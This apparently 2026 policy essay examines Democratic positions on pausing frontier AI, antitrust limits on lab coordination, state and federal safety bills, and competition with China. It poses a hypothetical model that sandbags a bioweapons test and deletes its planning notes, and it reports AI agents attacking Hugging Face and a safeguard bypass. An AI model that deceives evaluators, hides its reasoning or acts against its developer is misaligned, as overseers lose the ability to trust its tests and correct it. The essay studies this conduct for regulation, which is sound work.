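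Employees as well as executives have called for a slowdown. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. Many of them presumably own shares in their employers, so they aren't disinterested, but they asked for government action rather than permission to make a private deal. Even if a slowdown would benefit every signer and their employers financially, AI could still be dangerous enough to make it necessary.

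Some critics on the left more firmly reject the premise that AI could bring an apocalypse. An essay from the LPE Project, a network of legal scholars, argues that the real threat is a financial bubble. It faults Bernie Sanders for his "flirtations" with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is known for arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, and for relying on chatbots to make policy. The point about chatbots is fair, since Sanders's staff used ChatGPT to estimate how many jobs AI could replace. But a bubble wouldn't make AI safe, because a company running out of money might well cut its safety staff first.

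### The labs' plans to slow down together

Amodei (2026) set out his plan on September 12 in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His main reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that he feared a swarm like OpenAI's could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of "unchecked" progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei said explicitly that companies would not stop training models. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

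In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) reported that the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reported that Amodei wanted the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman disagreed, replying that the labs did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption.

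By November, Amodei was proposing legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, while still calling stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

OpenAI's leaders returned to the idea of an agreement on November 30, when Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, publicly proposed that competing labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. On December 4, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan published his company's figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that developers could easily game the measure.

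They want an agreement because slowing down alone would put a company at a disadvantage. Experts told Fortune (2026) in July that no single company could credibly do it without risking losing ground to less cautious rivals. Felstead notes that tens of thousands of people signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, but no lab paused.

### How antitrust law treats such an agreement

The Sherman Act forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain trade. Judges assess most of these agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few types, including agreements to limit output, as illegal *per se*, or automatically, whatever the reason for them. If the only two bakeries in a town agree to bake less bread, they have broken the law even if they sincerely believe that people eat too much of it.

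Felstead argues that a coordinated pause has the same form, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products. The slower pace that Amodei and Altman want is milder than a pause. But an agreement on how fast to improve models would still restrict competition, because the labs compete largely by improving them.

Even under the rule of reason, the labs might not be able to use safety as a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard a case about a society of engineers whose code of ethics banned competitive bidding. The society argued that competing on price would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The Court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient with AI developers, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had never bought anything from them. That is a reasonable hope, but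 few company lawyers would want to rely on it.

The legal risk also depends on how the agreement is designed. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models until someone has fixed the problem. If each company decides for itself under public pressure, there is little legal risk, but nothing holds the companies to the pause. A signed agreement would hold them to it but is the riskiest version legally, because the commitments, inspections and penalties that would make a pause work are also the best evidence of a conspiracy. An auditor with a separate contract with each company would fall somewhere in between.

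On September 18, within a week of Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a proposed class action against OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google. They argue that an agreed slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable. Successful antitrust plaintiffs get three times their losses, so if 20 million subscribers each lost $2 a month, a year's losses of $480 million would become $1.44 billion in damages. The suit shows that the antitrust risk of a slowdown is real, but the plaintiffs have a hard case. They must prove that the companies made an agreement, not just that their leaders said similar things on the same day, and they must estimate the value of models that were never built.

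It also shows why a narrow waiver might not be enough. The Justice Department can state in a business review letter that it does not intend to challenge a plan, and the FTC can give similar advice. Neither stops a state attorney general or a customer from suing. Such letters might suit the "safety conversations" that Amodei described, for instance about how to test models for dangerous abilities. To set an enforceable limit on progress, the companies would probably need Congress to grant them immunity. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies have sought a broad exemption from Congress and regulators that would cover a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond a waiver for conversations.

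Most antitrust specialists seem to want something short of an exemption for the labs. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law gives the labs more room to coordinate on safety than the debate suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) surveyed experts from across the political spectrum. Most opposed an exemption, but many wanted the agencies to publish guidance. One warned of a "long history" of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

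In 1980, for example, makers of steel electrical conduit, the pipe that protects wiring inside walls, recruited 230 people to join a fire safety association and vote against allowing plastic conduit in its model electrical code. They said plastic was a fire hazard, but it was also cheaper than steel. They won by four votes. A manufacturer of plastic conduit sued the country's largest producer of steel conduit and won, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict in 1988.

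This history is why anti-monopoly progressives suspect a cartel when AI companies offer to set safety standards together. Wimbish and Dayen saw signs that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already "operationalizing this cartelization" through a self-regulatory body. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an exemption "a ruse", but they also proposed a way to structure safety talks until Washington has better leadership. The labs' proposals do have the form of a cartel, but it is less clear that they have the purpose of one, because an ordinary cartel would not invite outside evaluators to watch its members at work.

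Some Republicans agree with the critics. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026). Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Democrats who wanted to grant one would therefore face resistance from both parties.

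### Would a pause required by law be different?

Congress received a similar request in 1969, when cigarette companies offered to jointly stop advertising on television and radio if Congress exempted them from antitrust law. Congress instead passed a law banning the ads, so the companies no longer needed an exemption. In the first year of the ban, they spent less on advertising and made more money. The critics were right that the companies stood to gain, but taking the ads off the air was still good policy.

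Felstead makes the same legal point about AI. If a statute required developers to stop at a certain threshold, obeying it would plainly not be a conspiracy. Even the plaintiffs in the September lawsuit do not object to companies asking Congress for regulation. The cartel argument is a good reason to reject a private deal among the labs, but it does not apply to the Sanders–Casar bill. If anything, it is a reason to prefer that bill, because elected officials would decide when development stops and restarts.

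Anti-monopoly progressives could still object that a pause would protect the leading companies. If the bill's computing threshold were its only rule, a leading lab could keep selling a model trained with far more computation than the threshold allows, while a challenger could not train one to match it. The challenger might be quite small, since many startups can raise enough money to reach the threshold. Doing so would take 10,000 chips about a month and, at $2 per chip per hour, cost about $14 million, not counting salaries and failed attempts.

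A short pause would probably protect the leaders, but others could catch up if it went on for long. In recent years, researchers have cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of roughly three a year. If that continued through a two-year pause, a challenger that stayed just under the threshold could match a model that had needed nine times as much computation when the pause began. Meanwhile, the leaders couldn't use their extra chips to train something bigger.

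Read literally, the bill's list of dangerous traits would take the best current models off the market, so the leading labs would immediately lose their main advantage. That would hurt OpenAI and Anthropic most, because they sell little besides AI. Google would still have its search engine, and Microsoft its office software and cloud service. Customers would have less reason to prefer one lab's model to another's, and would probably use whichever came with the products they already had. The bill could therefore weaken the AI labs and strengthen the older technology giants, whose power anti-monopoly progressives have spent years trying to reduce.

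The period after the pause matters more in the long run. Every developer of advanced AI would then need a federal charter. If getting one cost $20 million in lawyers and testing, a company with $20 billion in revenue could easily afford it, but many startups would give up. Large companies would also have more influence over the new department. Anti-monopoly progressives do not trust their own party to prevent this. When Hakeem Jeffries announced the House Democrats' AI commission in December 2025, Dayen complained that Jeffries had appointed the caucus's "most right-wing pro-business member" and a "pro-Big Tech" one, as The Nation (2025) reported. Congress could reduce the problem by making charters cheap for small developers and barring officials from taking jobs at the companies they had regulated.

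Antitrust law and the case for a slowdown also conflict in a way that better drafting cannot fix. Antitrust law assumes that competition gives people better products, but many advocates of a slowdown think competition makes AI dangerous, because each company cuts corners for fear that the others will. On their view, breaking up the leaders could leave more companies racing, some of them with less money for safety. Regulators keep airlines safe by grounding unsafe planes, so airlines, the usual example of an industry that competes hard and rarely has crashes, support the case for competition in AI only if someone has the power to stop a dangerous model. Nick Reese, a former Homeland Security official, told Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, that the public tolerates AI failures it would never accept from an airline.

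Some anti-monopoly remedies could also slow AI without a pause. If antitrust enforcers stopped chip makers and cloud companies from investing in AI developers, the developers would have to raise money elsewhere and would probably get less. A credible promise of no bailouts would also make lenders more careful. Neither measure would stop a company that could fund itself.

### Who in this wing supports a pause

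Sanders most clearly combines opposition to corporate power with support for a pause. In October 2025 he said the government should break up OpenAI, and less than a year later he proposed halting the development of its best models. Ocasio-Cortez, another critic of corporate power, has not clearly backed the September bill.

Khan has taken the danger seriously for years. While she was at the FTC, she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 15 percent, according to The Daily Beast. That is within the range Geoffrey Hinton gives, and many people would consider it high enough to justify a pause. As chair, however, she focused on the companies' deals, data and promises, relying on antitrust and consumer protection law. She does not appear to have endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill, and Warren was not among the sponsors named when Sanders and Casar unveiled it. Fear of AI is evidently not enough to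 make this wing support a pause.

Sanders and Casar could make their bill more attractive to anti-monopoly progressives by ruling out bailouts. A pause would hurt companies that had borrowed heavily to build data centers, and some of them would surely ask the federal government for help. The sponsors' summary of the bill does not mention bailouts.

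## Safety-focused legislators and the case for rules without a halt

Safety-focused legislators share Sanders's fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, but most of their bills would let companies keep training more capable models. They need Republican votes, want rules Congress could pass soon, and would rather stop a particular dangerous model than every model above a certain size.

Even with 56 seats in the Senate, Democrats will need four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster, and more to override a veto. Each of the main safety proposals in the House has a Republican sponsor, but Sanders and Casar named no Republican sponsor when they unveiled their bill.

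An episode in June strengthened the case for powers aimed at single models. Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, and the Commerce Department responded by barring foreign nationals from using it or a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The department lifted the controls later that month. LawAI, a legal research institute, complained that the problem had apparently surprised the government, that officials had relied on powers not designed for frontier AI, and that the company had no due process. It wanted Congress to replace these improvised measures with a proper law, whether or not the controls had been wise.

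### The state laws that came first

In 2024, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the first major bill on catastrophic AI risk. The bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down completely and let the state sue over serious harm. Khanna, Lofgren and Scott Peters of San Diego were among eight California Democrats in Congress who urged Newsom to veto it, and he did.

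Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and requires less than his first. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, it mainly requires each large developer to publish a plan for identifying and reducing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Companies must also report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but the law gives no official the power to block a model. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that the bill lost safety and liability provisions after the tech industry lobbied against them.

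Assemblyman Alex Bores, who later ran for Congress, wrote New York's RAISE Act, which originally went further. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul got that rule removed in negotiations before signing the act in December, about a week after Trump's order against state AI laws. The final version largely follows SB 53, though it gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

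Illinois's SB 315 added independent audits, which *A view from DC*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, called the main feature distinguishing it from the California and New York laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The laws make companies explain how they handle danger but let them decide whether to build or release a model.

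California has since moved toward firmer rules. Newsom signed two bills on September 9, 2026, that strengthen the state's requirements for independent assessments and audits of AI models, and called the bills "first-in-the-nation" safeguards, according to Beeton. The Illinois legislature had already passed its own audit requirement by early June. On November 18, California published recommendations that included baseline safety standards set by the state. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* reported that the recommendations would also allow emergency shutdowns, and warned that neither California nor Congress had defined what evidence would justify one.

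### The quarrel over Trahan's draft

Trahan and Obernolte released their discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, on June 4. Trump had signed an order that week setting up voluntary federal reviews of new models. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the two sponsors argued that the country needed a clear national framework to protect Americans and support innovation. Two more Democrats, Peters and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, and two more Republicans joined them in releasing the 269-page text, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

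The draft had much that safety advocates wanted. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists incident reporting, whistleblower protections and independent verification of developers' safety measures. But the draft would also have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, the preemption clause would even have overridden a California law that makes companies disclose summaries of their training data, a requirement that has little to do with catastrophic risk.

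The House Democratic commission rejected the draft, saying the text did "not meet the enormity of the moment" and "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", Roll Call reported. That was harsh, since a discussion draft is meant to start a dialogue. LawAI judged the draft the best federal framework so far, but thought the country would be better off without it because of preemption.

Trahan did not get united Republican support in exchange. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, favored preemption but said he would look to the chairman of the Energy and Commerce Committee, rather than Obernolte, for a bill. Chip Roy, a Texas conservative, called preemption a "non-starter".

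On July 21, Trahan and Obernolte followed with the FRONTIER Act, which narrowed the clause. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers handle those risks, and incident reporting. States could still regulate how people and businesses use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own purchases. The act would probably leave California's training-data law in place but override SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws, since the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists all three as examples of laws the clause targets.

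The sponsors also dropped the three-year limit on preemption, leaving the July text with no end date. States would lose fewer powers, but the loss could be permanent. A state could argue that an existing law imposes no "new" obligations, though Trahan's own summary would count against that argument.

Reactions were warmer this time. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, called the bill the "strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement published by Capitol Releases. Peters, who had once urged Newsom to veto SB 1047, said he had backed the June draft so that the sponsors could develop a better bill, and that the process had worked, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) was less satisfied, objecting in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill still preempted state safeguards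 and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. The July bill does let members of the public, presumably including employees, report safety incidents confidentially, but it does not protect employees from retaliation.

On November 19 the sponsors revised the bill again. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* pointed out that the July text used a single line in its definitions to create the office that would enforce the act. The revision addresses that gap.

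The same day, Don Beyer of Virginia, Sara Jacobs of California and the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy outlined a competing bill, the SAFE AI Act, that would let states adopt stronger protections. Maloy said it left room for "Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own." Her support weakens the argument that Democrats have to accept preemption to get any Republican help, though they would need many more Republicans to override a veto.

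The commission does not appear to have published the framework it promised by early December. Two of its leaders, Lieu and Gottheimer, have introduced narrower bills in the meantime.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as Obernolte introduced it in July, bases a company's duties on its size. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who starts training a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the Sanders–Casar threshold. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, the June draft considered only revenue, so a rich lab with nothing to sell could have trained frontier models without any obligations to the government.

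Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model by the time of its release, including the results of any tests for catastrophic risk. It would also have to tell the Commerce Department about any "critical safety incident", such as theft of a model or loss of control over one, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe the incident had occurred. If the incident threatened to kill or seriously injure someone soon, the developer would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency.

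A large developer is one that, over three years, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would also have to publish a safety plan, follow it, and pay an outside auditor to check every year that it was following the plan. Four times a year, it would have to report on the dangers of the models it uses internally. These reports matter because the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July ran partly on a model OpenAI had not released.

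The strictest rules would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that about five companies meet those thresholds. Each would have to hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would check whether the company follows its own plan, as an ordinary auditor does, and also whether the plan is good enough. It would report at least every six months.

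The bill defines a model as "good enough" if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, accounting for the likelihood and size of each. For example, a model that would bring $50 billion in benefits and had a 10 percent chance of causing a $100 billion disaster would pass, because the expected loss would be $10 billion. But no plausible benefit could outweigh a 10 percent chance of human extinction. The same test could approve every current model or none of them, depending on a verifier's estimate of the odds, and experts' estimates differ enormously.

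Only the Secretary of Commerce could stop a model. If its development, release or internal use presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", the secretary could suspend any of these with a provisional order of up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it with new findings each time. The company would get a hearing, but before a final order it could challenge a provisional one in court only on constitutional grounds. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, compared with a maximum of $1 million a day for most other violations. Anyone who willfully broke an order could also go to prison for up to ten years.

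The FRONTIER Act therefore allows a pause, but each order covers only one developer's models. A secretary could in principle issue orders against every frontier developer and keep renewing them, which would come close to what Sanders wants, but Trump's appointee would be unlikely to try.

The FRONTIER Act would also bar any other federal official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly referred to this section of the act. That would prevent a repeat of June's improvised export controls if officials justified them on that ground. A future law letting officials pause AI for the same reason would need to include the reference, which Congress could easily add but might overlook.

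The emergency power would be available as soon as the bill became law, but the audits would take longer. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write its rules, and large developers would have a year before their first safety plans and audits were due. The biggest companies would not need a verifier until a year after the department licensed the first one able to take on work. If that license came nine months after the bill passed, verification might not begin for 21 months. If the length of tasks AI can complete kept doubling every four months, the rate METR has estimated, it could grow more than 30-fold in that time. Safety-focused legislators are probably right that Congress could pass such a law sooner than a pause, but a pause would take effect faster once it passed.

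Another weakness is that the department could raise the bill's computing threshold but not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, equally dangerous models will fall below the threshold, and nobody will have to report on them. The threshold is an exception to the bill's approach of leaving most technical standards out of the statute, which the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praised because today's criteria will go out of date.

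### The other federal bills

The SAFE AI Act is still an outline. It would require frontier AI developers to have safety frameworks and report incidents, and would bring in outsiders to check their work. Jacobs said it would impose civil penalties and create "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" that pose a serious and immediate danger. The announcement, Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), does not give the size of the penalties, the threshold for coverage, or the agency that would hold the emergency power. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text. The proposal differs most clearly from the FRONTIER Act in how it treats the states. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling", almost the same words the unions had used in the spring.

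Lieu and Moran's AI Kill Switch Act is narrower but has the highest fines. A developer without a way to shut down a covered model could be fined up to $2 million a day. The Department of Homeland Security could issue shutdown orders in certain emergencies, including a loss of control, and a developer that ignored an order could be fined $20 million a day, twice the maximum under the FRONTIER Act. The department's cybersecurity agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the bill covers. Roll Call's account mentions neither preemption of state law nor a general duty to publish test results.

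Brad Carson, the president of ARI, said the bill would help ensure that people had "a foot ready at the brake". But nobody can order a shutdown until someone notices the danger, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice what its agents were doing in July. The reporting rule in the FRONTIER Act has the same limitation, because its 72-hour deadline starts when a developer learns what has happened.

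Gottheimer and the New York Republican Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on September 3, the day Sanders and Casar announced their ban. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish guidelines on how organizations can safely deploy AI agents. Common Dreams reported that the guidelines would be voluntary, and its account of the bill mentions no reporting requirements, shutdown powers or preemption. Clear guidelines could still help a business that wants to use agents but does not know what precautions to take. But three months earlier, Gottheimer had helped lead the commission in rejecting mandatory audits paired with preemption as inadequate.

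Senators have been working on a stronger bill. In September, Stan (2026) described a draft in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It would require AI companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harm (a "duty of care"), let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Two days later, ARI and a coalition of other groups asked Senate leaders not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones.

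### A model that deceives its testers

Suppose one of the biggest AI developers is testing an unreleased model's knowledge of biological weapons. The model recognizes the test, gives wrong answers on purpose, and deletes the notes where it planned this. An engineer later recovers the notes.

Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the company would first have to decide whether this was a critical safety incident. Deception counts only if the model used it against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The bill also excludes deception that occurs in "an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior". That exception probably would not apply here, because this test was about weapons, not honesty. If the company concluded the risk was materially higher, it would have until Thursday morning to tell the Commerce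 Department.

If the engineers had instead set a trap to see whether the model would cheat, the company would not have to report the same behavior as an incident. This exception makes sense, because a company that had to file a report whenever a trap worked might set fewer traps. But traps are one of the best ways to catch a deceptive model, so the exception would also keep some of the best evidence out of incident reports. The government might still learn of it through the company's quarterly summary or from its verifier.

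The verifier would then consider whether its last assessment still held, since the weapons test could no longer be trusted. If it decided not, it would have a week to tell the company and the department. The company would have another week to say what it planned to do, and the verifier would have a third week to judge whether that was enough. The July text sets fines for companies that withhold access or miss these deadlines, but none specifically for rejecting the verifier's advice. If the verifier saw an imminent catastrophic risk at any point, it would have to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

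Nothing up to this point would stop the company from training the model further. It could even release the model after publishing the required report, unless the secretary issued an emergency order. The secretary might have more room to act than the word "imminent" suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. On a literal reading, the chance has to exist now, but the disaster could be years away. A judge could read the clause more narrowly.

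The Kill Switch Act would require the company to have a working switch, but the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown only in an emergency. A model that cheated on a test without leaving the company's computers might not count as one, depending on the cybersecurity agency's rules. An order to shut the model down would not clearly prevent the company from training another. The Stop Rogue AI Act would require nothing of the company in this case. Under the SAFE AI Act, the company would have to report the deception if the final text counted it as an incident, and the government could step in if the danger was serious and immediate.

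California's SB 53 has almost the same clause on deception as the FRONTIER Act, including the exception for tests designed to elicit it, but usually gives companies 15 days to report an incident. The federal bill sets a shorter deadline than the state law it would replace. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would let the state order a company to stop.

The Sanders–Casar bill, by contrast, includes the ability to deceive humans on its list of forbidden traits, so the company would be breaking the law just by keeping the model.

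### Where these lawmakers stand on a pause

None of the best-known safety-focused legislators has clearly endorsed a general pause. Neither Wiener nor Bores appears to have said publicly whether he supports a federal one. Their silence is weak evidence of opposition, since their work has been in state legislatures and a single state could do little to pause an international industry.

Beyer said in November that recent incidents and warnings from experts showed the task was urgent, and that he hoped to "usher in an age of responsible AI innovation." He did not mention a pause. Lieu has warned that powerful AI systems can go rogue and even resist human intervention, and his remedy is the authority to shut down the systems that do. Moran, his Republican partner on the Kill Switch Act, said, "AI is going to keep advancing, and it should." A Democrat who wanted to turn the bill into a pause would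 presumably lose Moran's support.

Khanna comes closest to Sanders's position without backing a pause. Besides the federal agency and certification requirement he proposed after Coxon resigned, he wanted hearings with AI researchers, and he wanted legal protection for whistleblowers at AI companies, which the FRONTIER Act lacked in July. His position has moved a long way since 2024, when he opposed SB 1047, which did not require companies to get approval for anything.

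As Khanna described it, certification would apply to a model's release and leave companies free to train whatever they liked. This works for aviation because an aircraft maker can test a prototype over an empty desert. An AI model is harder to isolate, and the unreleased model that helped to attack Hugging Face would not yet have needed a certificate. To prevent a similar attack, Khanna's agency would also have to control how companies use and test models internally.

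Khanna's certification plan would also need reliable tests. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article that favors licensed verifiers, says nobody can yet tell when a powerful model has been tested enough to be called safe. If that is true, an official who required proof of safety would have to refuse every frontier model, and certification would become a pause on releases. An official with lower standards would approve models without knowing whether they were safe. Khanna would have to decide how much uncertainty to accept before his plan could become a bill.

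### Whether audits can stop a race

People who want a pause object that audits examine companies one at a time and do nothing about the competition among them, which is where the danger comes from. A company can follow its safety plan exactly and still be rushing because its rivals are. If an auditor suggested three more months of tests, the company would have to weigh that advice against the chance that a competitor would overtake it in that time.

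The FRONTIER Act could make this worse, because each company would choose and pay its own verifier. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. To prevent this, the bill would require verifiers to be independent of the AI industry and let the government revoke their licenses. But it would also protect them from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, unless a victim could prove willful misconduct. Few firms might take the job without that protection, because one mistake could bankrupt them, but it also means that a careless verifier would mainly risk losing its license.

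Supporters of regulation reply that a company can spend three months fixing a dangerous weakness without falling behind if its rivals have to fix the same one. Chris Murphy said the right regulations could "easily" solve the problem. Jacobs argued that companies now write their own rules, and that under her bill safety would no longer depend on their promises. If one company raced ahead anyway, an emergency order could stop it without punishing the others.

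"Easily" is an exaggeration, but the reply is sound when a verifier can see the weakness and the law makes the company fix it. Seat belts did not put any carmaker at a disadvantage once every car had to have them. The July text falls short of this because it does not clearly require a company to follow its verifier's advice. ARI and its allies want to close this gap, and in a September letter they asked for the government, rather than AI companies, to set "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards" (ARI, 2026). The Future of Life Institute, an earlier advocate of a pause, signed the letter, although the letter's minimum demands did not include a pause.

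Common standards would do less about dangers that nobody knows how to test for, which worry supporters of a pause most. If five companies all pass the same inadequate test, they can all keep racing to build more powerful models. But a pause alone would not produce better tests. The Sanders–Casar bill would end its pause once a new department had a process for reviewing models, and that department would need the same tests that the FRONTIER Act's verifiers lack. The small groups that now do the best independent work, such as METR and Apollo Research, depend on whatever access companies will give them. A law that guaranteed verifiers access would help them learn faster and give a later Congress better evidence about whether to stop, but companies would keep training larger models in the meantime.

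## China and the use of the time a pause would buy

Two objections to a pause come from more than one wing of the party. The first is that Chinese companies would overtake American ones if only the American companies stopped. The second is that a pause would be useless, or even dangerous, unless its supporters knew what they wanted to do with the time.

### The fear of losing the lead

Democrats helped make a lead over China a national goal. In September 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, said the United States must maintain "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Three weeks later, the Biden administration restricted sales of the best AI chips to China. A Democrat who still thinks this way can favor strict rules for AI companies but oppose a pause. A model that can find software flaws or plan a military operation is valuable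 to any government, and American law does not bind Chinese companies. If American companies stopped for long enough, the most capable models would be Chinese, and an authoritarian government would have a say in how people everywhere used them.

Few prominent Democrats have made this argument publicly against Sanders. In August, Otterbein and Thompson asked the party's possible presidential candidates whether they worried that regulation could make the country lose the AI arms race, but the answers they reported were mostly about data centers. Murphy's office sent them an essay about his recent trip to Silicon Valley, where he "could divine very few 'American values'" guiding AI development, which, if he is right, would make an American victory less valuable than it sounds.

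Trump makes the argument more freely. In September he told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot", according to Roll Call. Democrats may be reluctant to repeat an argument he uses against regulation.

The American lead over China is probably a matter of months. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated around the start of 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The best openly available Chinese models were still some months behind late that year. If Chinese companies kept up their pace during a one-year American pause, they would go from seven months behind to five months ahead.

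That simple calculation probably exaggerates the danger. Chinese developers learn from American models, partly by training on their answers, and would have less to copy if the Americans stopped. They also have fewer good chips than the Americans. But the Sanders–Casar bill would create a problem that a pause alone would not. The traits it forbids include the ability to hack into computers, so American banks and hospitals could lose the models that help them find holes in their own software, while Chinese hackers kept theirs. The bill's ban on superintelligence would also continue after the pause ended, whatever China did.

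### Whether to stop before China agrees

Casar answered people who want an international agreement first by comparing AI with other industries, which cannot set their own safety rules. That is a fair reply to companies that would rather make voluntary promises, but it does not address China. The bill goes a little further, as it would require its new AI department to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence. Sanders also urged Trump to work with Xi on limits to AI.

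Khanna, the top Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, would start with the more modest agreement on inspections and safety standards that he called for in September. It would let both countries keep developing AI, so neither would have to trust the other to stop.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2040*, has a fuller answer to the China objection than Casar does. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland argued that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies should resume as slowly as they could without losing. He was replying to Amodei, who had written that "we must not allow authoritarian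 states to build AI first". Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so slowing down at home cannot be enough.

The bill would carry out only the first part of this plan. The pause would end when the department was ready, even if talks with China were going well. Neither the sponsors' summary nor Roll Call's account mentions a clause that would end the pause early if China refused to negotiate. An American negotiator would have little to bargain with beyond the president's control over the pace of appointments.

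The two sides also disagree about what losing a race with China would mean. If nobody can control a superintelligence, it hardly matters which country builds one first. The China objection is strongest for AI that is much better than today's but that its owners can still control, because a country could gain a great deal from it.

### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Xi made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency Xinhua, announced that the two countries would hold talks on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026), reported no major breakthroughs. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement, but argued that Washington and Beijing needed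 to get into the habit of talking before a crisis.

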